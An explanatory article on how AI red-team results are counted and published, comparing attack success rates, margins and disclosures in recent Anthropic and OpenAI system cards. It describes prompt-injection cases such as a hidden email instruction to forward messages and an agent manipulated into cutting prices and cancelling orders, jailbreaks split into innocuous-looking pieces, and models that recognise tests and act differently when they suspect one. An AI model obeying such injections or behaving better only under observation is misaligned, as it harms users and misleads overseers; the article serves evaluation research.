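# How AI red-team results are published: probe counts, languages and reporting norms

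## What red-team reports count and how they express it

Red teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail or do harm. Developers do it before they release a model, and governments and outside firms do it before and after release. Many publish their results, often as the percentage of attacks that worked. The name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists adopted it for breaking into a particular network the way a real intruder would, and AI testers borrowed it from them.

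CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in 2025 that "red teaming" is less precisely defined in AI than in cybersecurity, and two US agencies define it differently. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from NIST, the federal standards institute, covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often together with its developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by third parties. CISA's definition would exclude a company's attacks on its own model, and so a good part of what developers publish as red teaming.

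### Red teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of test inputs, which makes models easy to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming, by contrast, as dynamic and adversarial, since the tester can look at what the system did and change the attack. Drawing on the work of Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that a red team can also find harms nobody has thought of yet, which a benchmark cannot measure, but that red teaming takes much more human effort.

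The two methods can give different results for the same model. Using fixed test inputs, researchers at Anthropic had found that a simple instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless made a language model less toxic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack such a model in conversation. By the attackers' own ratings, it did no better than a model without the instruction. Ganguli and colleagues guessed that the fixed inputs had been less adversarial than a determined person's attacks.

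Red teaming and benchmarking overlap in practice. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a test of whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index takes these techniques from red teaming but presents its results on a leaderboard, as a benchmark does.

CSET noted that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. When a red team finds no weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of probes and the rarity of the harm. Kaur (2026) worked out this limit mathematically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

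### Who attacks, and what they attack

Most published figures concern jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent sends the messages when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker does not have to target a particular person and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

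A rate also depends on how much of the product the testers attacked, so anyone quoting one should specify the configuration. A bare model is the language model alone, as a programmer reaches it. A product adds safeguards, including filters, classifiers that block suspicious requests, and a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions from the company that runs the service. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in two configurations. The bare model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, and the model with the claude.ai system prompt did so 99.53% of the time. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, roughly an elevenfold difference. Neither test included the further safeguards that Anthropic runs in production. The company also grades strictly, so many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

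Whole products also have weaknesses that a model alone does not. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's testers chained several techniques against a complete application until they could extract private user data. Testers would have been very unlikely to find this attack by testing only the language model.

### Probes, runs, scenarios and attempts

A probe is one adversarial input sent to the system under test. A run is one execution of a probe. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a probe that fails once may work the next time, and careful testers repeat it. Anthropic tested its coding agent with 122 prompts, ran each one ten times and reported 1,220 tests. Only 61 of the prompts were malicious, however. The other 61 were sensitive requests that the agent should help with. The refusal rate in that evaluation therefore rests on 610 runs of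 61 different probes. (Anthropic also uses the word "probe" for something quite different, a safeguard that flags hidden instructions; "injection detector" is a less confusing name for it.)

A scenario is a test situation with a defined goal for the attacker, such as getting an email assistant to forward private messages. An attempt is one try at reaching that goal. It may be a single probe or a campaign, which is a connected series in which each probe draws on the answer to the last. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker may call the target model up to 400 times in a session. It learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Each session is one attempt at one scenario, though it may contain hundreds of probes. Anthropic reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests to Fable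 5.1 in roughly 74 hours. That figure measures effort and cannot serve as the denominator of a success rate, because a single request need not be a complete attack.

A judge then decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain strings of text, or another language model, and different judges may score the same answers differently.

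### One test, several rates

Suppose a company tests an email assistant against prompt injection. It writes 20 scenarios and has an attacker make 50 attempts at each, for a total of 1,000. The judge counts 30 successes, all in 6 of the scenarios.

The attack success rate is 3% when counted by attempt (30 of 1,000) and 30% when counted by scenario (6 of 20). The 3% is the average success rate of a single attempt. The 30% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 50 attempts succeeded, and it would probably have been lower had the company stopped at ten attempts per scenario.

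Readers can't calculate the share of scenarios broken from the per-attempt success rate, or the reverse, without knowing how the successes were distributed across scenarios. If every attempt had had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would have broken any given scenario with a probability of 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, and the attacker would have broken about 16 of the 20. The attacker broke only 6 because the successes were concentrated in those scenarios, where 30 of 300 attempts (10%) succeeded. No attempt succeeded in the other 14.

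Many reports give a third figure, success within k attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts on a scenario works. If the 30 successes were spread evenly, five to each of the 6 weak scenarios, ten new attempts at one of those scenarios would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success. Averaged over all 20 scenarios, the chance is just under 20%. The company could therefore accurately report the same results as 3%, 20% or 30%.

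Real figures follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the successes must have clustered here too.

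Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but the published figure is generally the share of attack goals reached under whatever rule the researchers chose. They criticize a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one against the same model. Huang's team drew one response per harmful request for the older method, but drew 392 for their own and kept the most promising. A request that works only once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the gap in reported rates cannot establish which method is better.

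Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of that model by Chu and colleagues had scored 88%. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone evidently accounts for much of the success.

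### Where the results appear

Developers report mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The system card for Opus 4.6 is 212 pages long. Research papers vary more. Some report only success rates, while Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations on over 100 products to offer lessons and case studies instead. That is a legitimate use of red teaming, because a single reproducible failure can be worth knowing about however often it occurs. Governments publish reports on tests by their own institutes, and organisers of public contests, in which anyone may attack a set of models, publish the entrants' results.

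Units differ most in the posts and web pages of firms that test models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for Scale AI, reports that the leading open-weight model, whose files anybody can download, produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. Scale sells such testing, which is a reason to look closely at the method but hardly a reason to dismiss the numbers.

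*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of breaking each model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, has 78 model reports and draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Its units differ by column. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance of a break within one attempt, and for cheating by agents, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

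### From typing to automation

Much of this way of reporting goes back to Anthropic's 2022 study. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to make AI assistants say harmful things in conversation. They collected 38,961 attacks, about eight times as many as in the similar dataset they used for comparison. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Afterward, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, though later reviewers often disagreed with those ratings.

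The attacks were spread over twelve models, four types in three sizes. One model received 17,739 of them because the team wanted training data from it, while the least tested received 1,151. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The platform's pay rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template, changing a word or a letter each time, so the collection contains fewer independent probes than attacks.

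Anthropic released the transcripts in August 2022. Ganguli and colleagues judged that the benefits of release outweighed the risks. Other researchers could use the data to build safer systems and study attacks, but someone could also train a deliberately harmful model on it, and the transcripts might expose weaknesses in deployed products. The team also regretted having decided "in a vacuum", without shared norms for releasing such findings.

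People typed all of those attacks by hand. The workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so the whole collection took up to about 3,900 hours, and they earned at least $60,000 in total. Automated attackers now do much of this work. Microsoft's team moved from fully manual probing to work supported by PyRIT, its open-source tool, which generates variations of a probe, conducts multi-turn attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models less reliable at judging answers about medicine, weapons or hacking, so they still want specialists to judge those.

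Automation has made it easy to send large numbers of probes, so a large total may mean many different attacks or the same few repeated thousands of times. To judge a published rate, readers need to know how many probes the testers sent, in which languages, and what the publisher discloses about the scenarios, the judge and the safeguards in place.

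## Anthropic: seven languages, stated margins and attempts per scenario

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted organisations that work in biology or cybersecurity. The card gives enough counts and margins of error for a reader to work out much of the data behind its percentages. One of those margins is inconsistent with the others.

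This card is no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November. Two days later, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the successor's card under headings that match the September ones (safeguards and harmlessness, agentic safety, prompt injection), so the layout of the tests has carried over to the new model.

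### Harmful requests in seven languages

In the broadest test, a tester sends one harmful request, the model answers once, and a grader decides whether the answer helped with the harm. Anthropic drew the requests from 16 areas of its usage policy and sent them in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The card gives the rates as 94.67% ± 0.73 percentage points for the bare model and 99.53% ± 0.08 percentage points with the claude.ai system prompt.

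The margins show which differences between models are too small to matter. Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before, scored 96.34% (±0.16) without the system prompt and 98.54% (±0.14) with it. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without the system prompt and better with it, and both gaps are well outside the margins. Opus 5 therefore ranks higher for a company building its own product on the bare model, but Fable 5.1 ranks higher for a person using claude.ai.

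A model can raise its harmless response rate by refusing everything, so Anthropic also ran a matching set of benign requests on sensitive subjects, in the same policy areas and languages. The model refused none of them without the system prompt and 0.34%, or about one in 300, with it. That seems a small increase in refusals, given that the prompt removed roughly nine-tenths of the harmful answers.

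The card doesn't break down the results by language. It pools all seven into one rate, which can hide a weak language. If each language had an equal share of the prompts and six of them had a failure rate of 4%, the seventh would need a failure rate of about 13% to produce the overall 5.33%. The card contains no evidence for or against this. Anthropic does say which subjects lowered the result (mostly illegal drugs, then disordered eating and targeted violence), so it evidently sorts the answers by subject, and sorting them by language would be no harder.

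Anthropic also doesn't state the total number of prompts, or whether testers translated one set into seven languages or wrote a separate set for each. The list of languages is decent but omits obvious ones, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The card lists no languages for the multi-turn conversations, agent tests or prompt injection tests.

### Estimating a hidden count from a margin

A stated margin makes it possible to estimate the missing total. The margin around a percentage shrinks as the number of answers grows, in a known way. If the answers are independent and the margin is the usual 95% one, then

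margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n the number of answers. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The election test supports the assumption that Anthropic reports 95% margins. Anthropic states that the test used 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, modelled on patterns in real use. The bare model gave a harmless response to 99.67% (±0.66) of the harmful prompts, or all but one of the 300. Putting those figures into the formula for a 95% margin gives an n of about 293, close to the actual 300.

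A second check uses the rate at which Opus 5 wrongly refused benign election prompts, which was 0.17% ± 0.33 percentage points. The formula gives about 600 answers, but there were only 300 prompts. Anthropic probably counts each prompt twice, because it pools answers from Opus 5 with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The formula therefore recovers the number of answers, which may be larger than the number of different prompts.

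The formula also works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. A rate of 99.67% plus a margin of 0.66 percentage points exceeds 100%, which is impossible, and with no failures the formula can't give a meaningful margin.

For the main test, 94.67% ± 0.73% gives

n ≈ 3.84 × 0.9467 × 0.0533 / 0.0073² ≈ 3,600

This estimate assumes a 95% margin and independent prompts, and the other rows of the same results suggest that it is too low.

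| Model | Bare model | Implied answers | With claude.ai system prompt | Implied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73% | 3,600 | 99.53% ± 0.08% | 28,000 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16% | 53,000 | 98.54% ± 0.14% | 28,000 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15% | 55,000 | 99.20% ± 0.07% | 62,000 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21% | 26,000 | 99.54% ± 0.07% | 36,000 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% ± 0.20% | 27,000 | not tested | |

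The implied counts are rough, especially where the margin is tiny. A printed 0.07 could be anything from 0.065 to 0.075, so the implied count of 36,000 could be anywhere from about 31,000 to 42,000. Most rows still fit a set of about 27,000 answers, or about twice that for models that ran both with and without thinking. The bare Fable 5.1 figure is far from both counts.

The results for single subjects also suggest that the sixteen areas together had more than 3,600 answers. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, Anthropic reports 95.69% ± 0.96% on requests about disordered eating, which implies about 1,700 answers, and 99.30% ± 0.34% on suicide and self-harm, which implies about 2,300. If both sets belong to the overall test, as seems likely, these two subjects alone account for about 4,000 answers.

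A set of 27,000 answers would have produced a margin of about ±0.27, and Anthropic doesn't explain why its stated margin is wider. The wider margin could be a mistake, or it could come from a stricter calculation that treats the seven language versions of a prompt as related. The second explanation is a guess, based on 3,600 being close to a seventh of 26,000. The test probably had roughly 27,000 answers per setting, but the number of different prompts is unknown. There might be fewer than 4,000 if every prompt existed in all seven languages. Fable 5.1 ranks below Opus 5 on the bare-model test either way.

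The same arithmetic is more useful on small tests. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt behaved appropriately 60% of the time, ±14 points. That margin implies about 47 conversations, but the number was very probably 50, since the comparable models' scores (54% and 58%) are also whole numbers out of 50. If so, Mythos 5's 54% and its successor's 60% differ by only three conversations, and Anthropic rightly calls the two models comparable here. The claude.ai system prompt had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 60% to 94%, or from about 30 appropriate conversations to 47.

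### Tests with stated counts

Anthropic gives task counts for its tests of agent misuse. One test has 112 harmful tasks for a model that operates a computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The model refused 85.71% of them, or 96 of 112. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, averaged over its two thinking settings, which is equivalent to 105 tasks.

In the coding test, which ran 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts ten times each, the model refused 90.3% of the malicious runs and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused only 83.6% of the malicious runs. Anthropic gives no margins for this test, and the right margin depends on how much the ten runs of a prompt differ. If all 610 malicious runs were independent, the margin on the 90.3% would be about ±2.3 points. If the model always treated a given prompt the same way, the effective sample size would be 61 and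 the margin about ±7.4 points. The 6.7-point gap between the two models is convincing evidence of a difference in the first case but weak evidence in the second. Results for each prompt would show how much the runs differ, but the card gives only totals.

Anthropic ran agent-misuse tests again for Claude Opus 5.5, whose card came out on 22 September. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with permitted security work and refused malicious requests least often. Reporting both results matters because either one alone would make the model look plainly better or plainly worse.

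The test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, 160 in all. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user, gradually revealing the deceptive purpose. Partial help counts as a failure. The suite replaces an older one, so earlier cards have no scores for it. Anthropic warns against comparing rates between subjects, since each has its own grading rules.

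Outside firms contributed the largest counts. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts to Fable 5.1 on cyber misuse and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Like Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests, this count measures effort. The card doesn't report how many separate goals the prompts covered or how many were variants of each other.

Trajectory Labs' work is more informative because Anthropic describes what the testers found. They reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in one, Fable 5.1 had only found and fixed a weakness, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, each with a second,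 weaker model supplying the critical steps.

The number of breaks is therefore 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on the rule. Anthropic accurately states that nobody obtained a working exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. The company expects that weaker models would have produced comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but the card reports no test of this. A real attacker is also free to use two models. Because Anthropic published the whole chain of decisions, readers can apply a stricter rule.

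### Forty scenarios, two hundred attempts each

The prompt injection tests show most clearly how much a rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade unchanged on the same scenarios against the newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 for each model and setting.

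Without injection detectors, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (77.5%). The per-attempt rate is the better guide to the risk from a single malicious file that an agent happens to read. If an attacker can keep trying and loses nothing by failing, the per-scenario rate applies.

Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic reports results for both versions. The results below are for models with thinking turned on. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts, then the scenarios with at least one success.

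| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with detectors | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31/40 | 2.05%, 18/40 | 56.87%, 38/40 | 12.80%, 36/40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31/40 | 2.42%, 20/40 | 86.87%, 40/40 | 34.09%, 39/40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27/40 | 0.39%, 11/40 | 90.93%, 40/40 | 18.21%, 40/40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7/40 | 0.09%, 5/40 | 19.47%, 36/40 | 15.76%, 35/40 |

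Opus 5's result rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when only the attacker changed, with the same scenarios and number of attempts. The ranking of the models changed too. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older Shade, but was the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. The first column is therefore a poor basis for choosing Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, because it reflects the older Shade much more than Opus 5.

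It's hard to say whether these rates are too high or too low as a guide to real attacks. Anthropic considers the test very permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each repeated attempt. That is a fair point about the absolute rates. But Gray Swan trained Shade against older models and didn't let it adapt to the new ones, whereas someone with access to Fable 5.1 could adapt their attacks to it. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version as its main coding test and describes it as a stress test.

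### What the injection detectors change

The detectors inspect the material an agent has fetched before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt only fell from 38 to 36 of 40. For Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by four-fifths, but at least one attempt still succeeded in every scenario.

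Whether this is good protection depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. If each failure raises the chance of detection, making attacks several times less likely to work helps a lot, but it would barely hinder an attacker who can try 200 times without consequence. A company's detectors would look excellent if it published only the rate by attempt and useless if it published only the rate by scenario, so publishing both is the most helpful thing Anthropic does in this part of the card.

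At very low attack success rates, the figures are mostly noise. With thinking turned off, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse against the older Shade with detectors (0.20% of attempts succeeded) than without them (0.15%), a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts. In a similar test of computer use, with 14 scenarios and 2,800 attempts, attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower success rate per attempt but the higher rate per scenario, and Anthropic rightly does not call either model better.

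### When an older model answers

Much of the Fable 5.1 result reflects answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8 for an answer rather than refuse it. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and its September card is the first to include fallbacks in the prompt injection results.

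In the coding test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 0.64 suggests that about 89% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

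The classifier sent Fable 5.1 only the 2,826 requests that didn't look like a cyberattack, and these may well have been the weaker attacks. The test therefore doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 itself is nearly immune, because we can't tell from it how the model would have handled the requests that went to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic was still right to test it this way, since people use the product with the fallback in place. A test of the bare model would also have missed a side effect of the fallback. A safeguard against misuse by the user passes the work to a model that outsiders can hijack more easily. The same effect appeared on a smaller scale in browser use. Anthropic replayed attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without the extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Of those 29, 20 took effect on Opus 4.8, although sessions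 fell back to it in only 11% of attempts. About one in six attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those without. On Gray Swan's separate injection benchmark, however, the fallback made no visible difference. Anthropic says all the successful browser attacks were of low severity and that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Corrections and comparisons between cards

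Counting the fallback makes older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the June card for Fable 5, put the model's rate under adaptive coding attacks at 0.41% of attempts, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September Anthropic reported 9.70% for the same model, more than twenty times the earlier rate. The fallback must explain much of the increase, since Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests in the September test. But it can't easily explain all of it, because Digital Applied put Opus 4.8 itself at 2.09% in June, far below its rate as a fallback in September. Either the attacker or the settings had also changed, or the June figures included safeguards that the September ones leave out.

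Anthropic notes under many of its results that scores for previous models differ from earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests. Readers should therefore compare models only within one card, where everything ran on the same version. For example, when Anthropic updated its automated jailbreak test, in which an attacker can rewind the conversation, it removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and fixed the number of runs at eight per model. It then reran four models on the new version, which made their scores comparable.

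One change corrected a mistake Gray Swan had found. Some runs in earlier cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking, because a new default in Anthropic's API switched thinking on whenever the tester didn't set it explicitly. The error affected the coding and computer-use tests for all the Claude 5 models that ran in both settings, and the September card has the corrected figures. Against Sonnet 5, the stronger Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without.

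Anthropic records smaller corrections in a dated list at the front of a card. Two days after releasing the June card, it corrected the model's name on several charts and a wrongly stated effort setting. One day after releasing the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and updated an outside research group's findings to match the group's latest report. The dated list lets a reader who quoted the first version find out what changed.

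A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the November card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's own analysis found that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit is separate from the harmful-request and injection tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct their rates. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its published refusal rate will be too high, and testing more prompts won't fix that.

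## What OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Chinese developers publish

OpenAI used to describe its red teaming mainly by the people who did it. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it reported more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. For GPT-5, it reported over 400 outside testers and more than 5,000 hours of work, or about 12 hours each, according to an early 2026 VentureBeat comparison of developers' disclosures. These totals measure effort, and the language count doesn't show which languages were tested, because a Korean speaker may have written every probe in English.

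OpenAI now relies heavily on automated attackers, and the more useful figures in its recent cards are success rates.

### OpenAI's recent system cards

The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* system card was adapted from StrongReject, an academic test that uses known jailbreaks. A model can do well on such a test by learning to recognise those jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has two jailbreak tests that make that strategy harder. Both are run on the main model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production.

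In a September test, OpenAI sent Astra a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity and reported the share it refused, with a 95% confidence interval. Other models had written the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly, as OpenAI points out. The gap between Astra and its predecessors partly reflects this choice of prompts. The same may be true in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refuses 59%. A more convincing result is that Astra refused most of the September prompts that came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Those prompts made up half the set.

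The other test uses attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. OpenAI reports a worst-case defence rate, which counts the model as passing only if it withholds unsafe help in all n attempts. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the attacker's success rate within n attempts, which is the same kind of figure as Anthropic's rate by scenario.

OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injections hidden in material an agent reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The improvement looks larger when expressed as a failure rate, which fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

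Gray Swan also attacked a version of Astra with safeguards on. It used 1,810 attacks from its public contests and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085

which gives a p of about 0.6%. Successes usually cluster in a few weak scenarios, and in that case the average per attempt must be higher than 0.6%. Gray Swan's attacks thus succeeded at nearly three times the 0.21% rate of OpenAI's own test, or more. The attacks and scenarios differed, so both figures can be right, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would get too rosy a picture. OpenAI also averages the 8.5% over "behaviors", the harmful actions that the attacks aim at, and gives no count of them beside the result. The 1,810 attacks might cover 30 goals or 300.

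Astra's figures don't apply to the models most people use. In October OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, quotes OpenAI's indirect injection scores as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Luna failed on 4.20% of attacks, twenty times Astra's rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Luna failed on only 2.94% in August, so the free model may have become easier to hijack while the flagship improved. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 3.77% in August and apparently the same in September's card, which suggests that the test had not changed much.

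OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the safety overview, OpenAI says it saw jailbreak resistance worsen and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for reporting this plainly and adds that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

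An outside test of the same model supports testing with safeguards both on and off. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received several versions of the model on 26 October, with different safeguards switched off, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biological classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused all of them, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The group delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after getting access and four days before the release.

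### GPT-Red and the several rates of GPT-5.6

Many of OpenAI's recent figures depend on GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *GPT-Red*. The model trains alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward when a valid attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting attacks and finishing their task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

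The best-known result compares GPT-Red with people. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 prompt injection contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, the same target the human contestants had faced. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the contestants in 13%.

Part of GPT-Red's lead over the people comes from being able to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack per scenario, and did much better when it could try out drafts on the target. But GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both could do this. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

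The other comparison is much smaller. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker ran three times from a fresh start, and Wallace and colleagues plot the mean and range. The two did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red kept making progress after GPT-5.5 stalled. Each scenario is worth ten percentage points, and the results aren't independent because the attackers could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. The test therefore can't give a precise success rate, but it is reasonable evidence that the training helped on hard cases.

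OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is a case study with three goals and no success rate, but unlike the percentages, it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real product.

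OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and measured how well the new model resisted. The answer depends heavily on the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the rebuilt contest | under 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |
| People's attacks from the 2025 contest | none |

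The 0.05% figure is the least informative of the four. It comes from testing GPT-5.6 against the same attacker that supplied the model's training material. It also concerns direct injections, in which the user types the attack and tries to override the instructions of the company running the service. Anthropic has dropped its own measure of direct injection because, as VentureBeat reported, it considers indirect attacks the more relevant threat to businesses.

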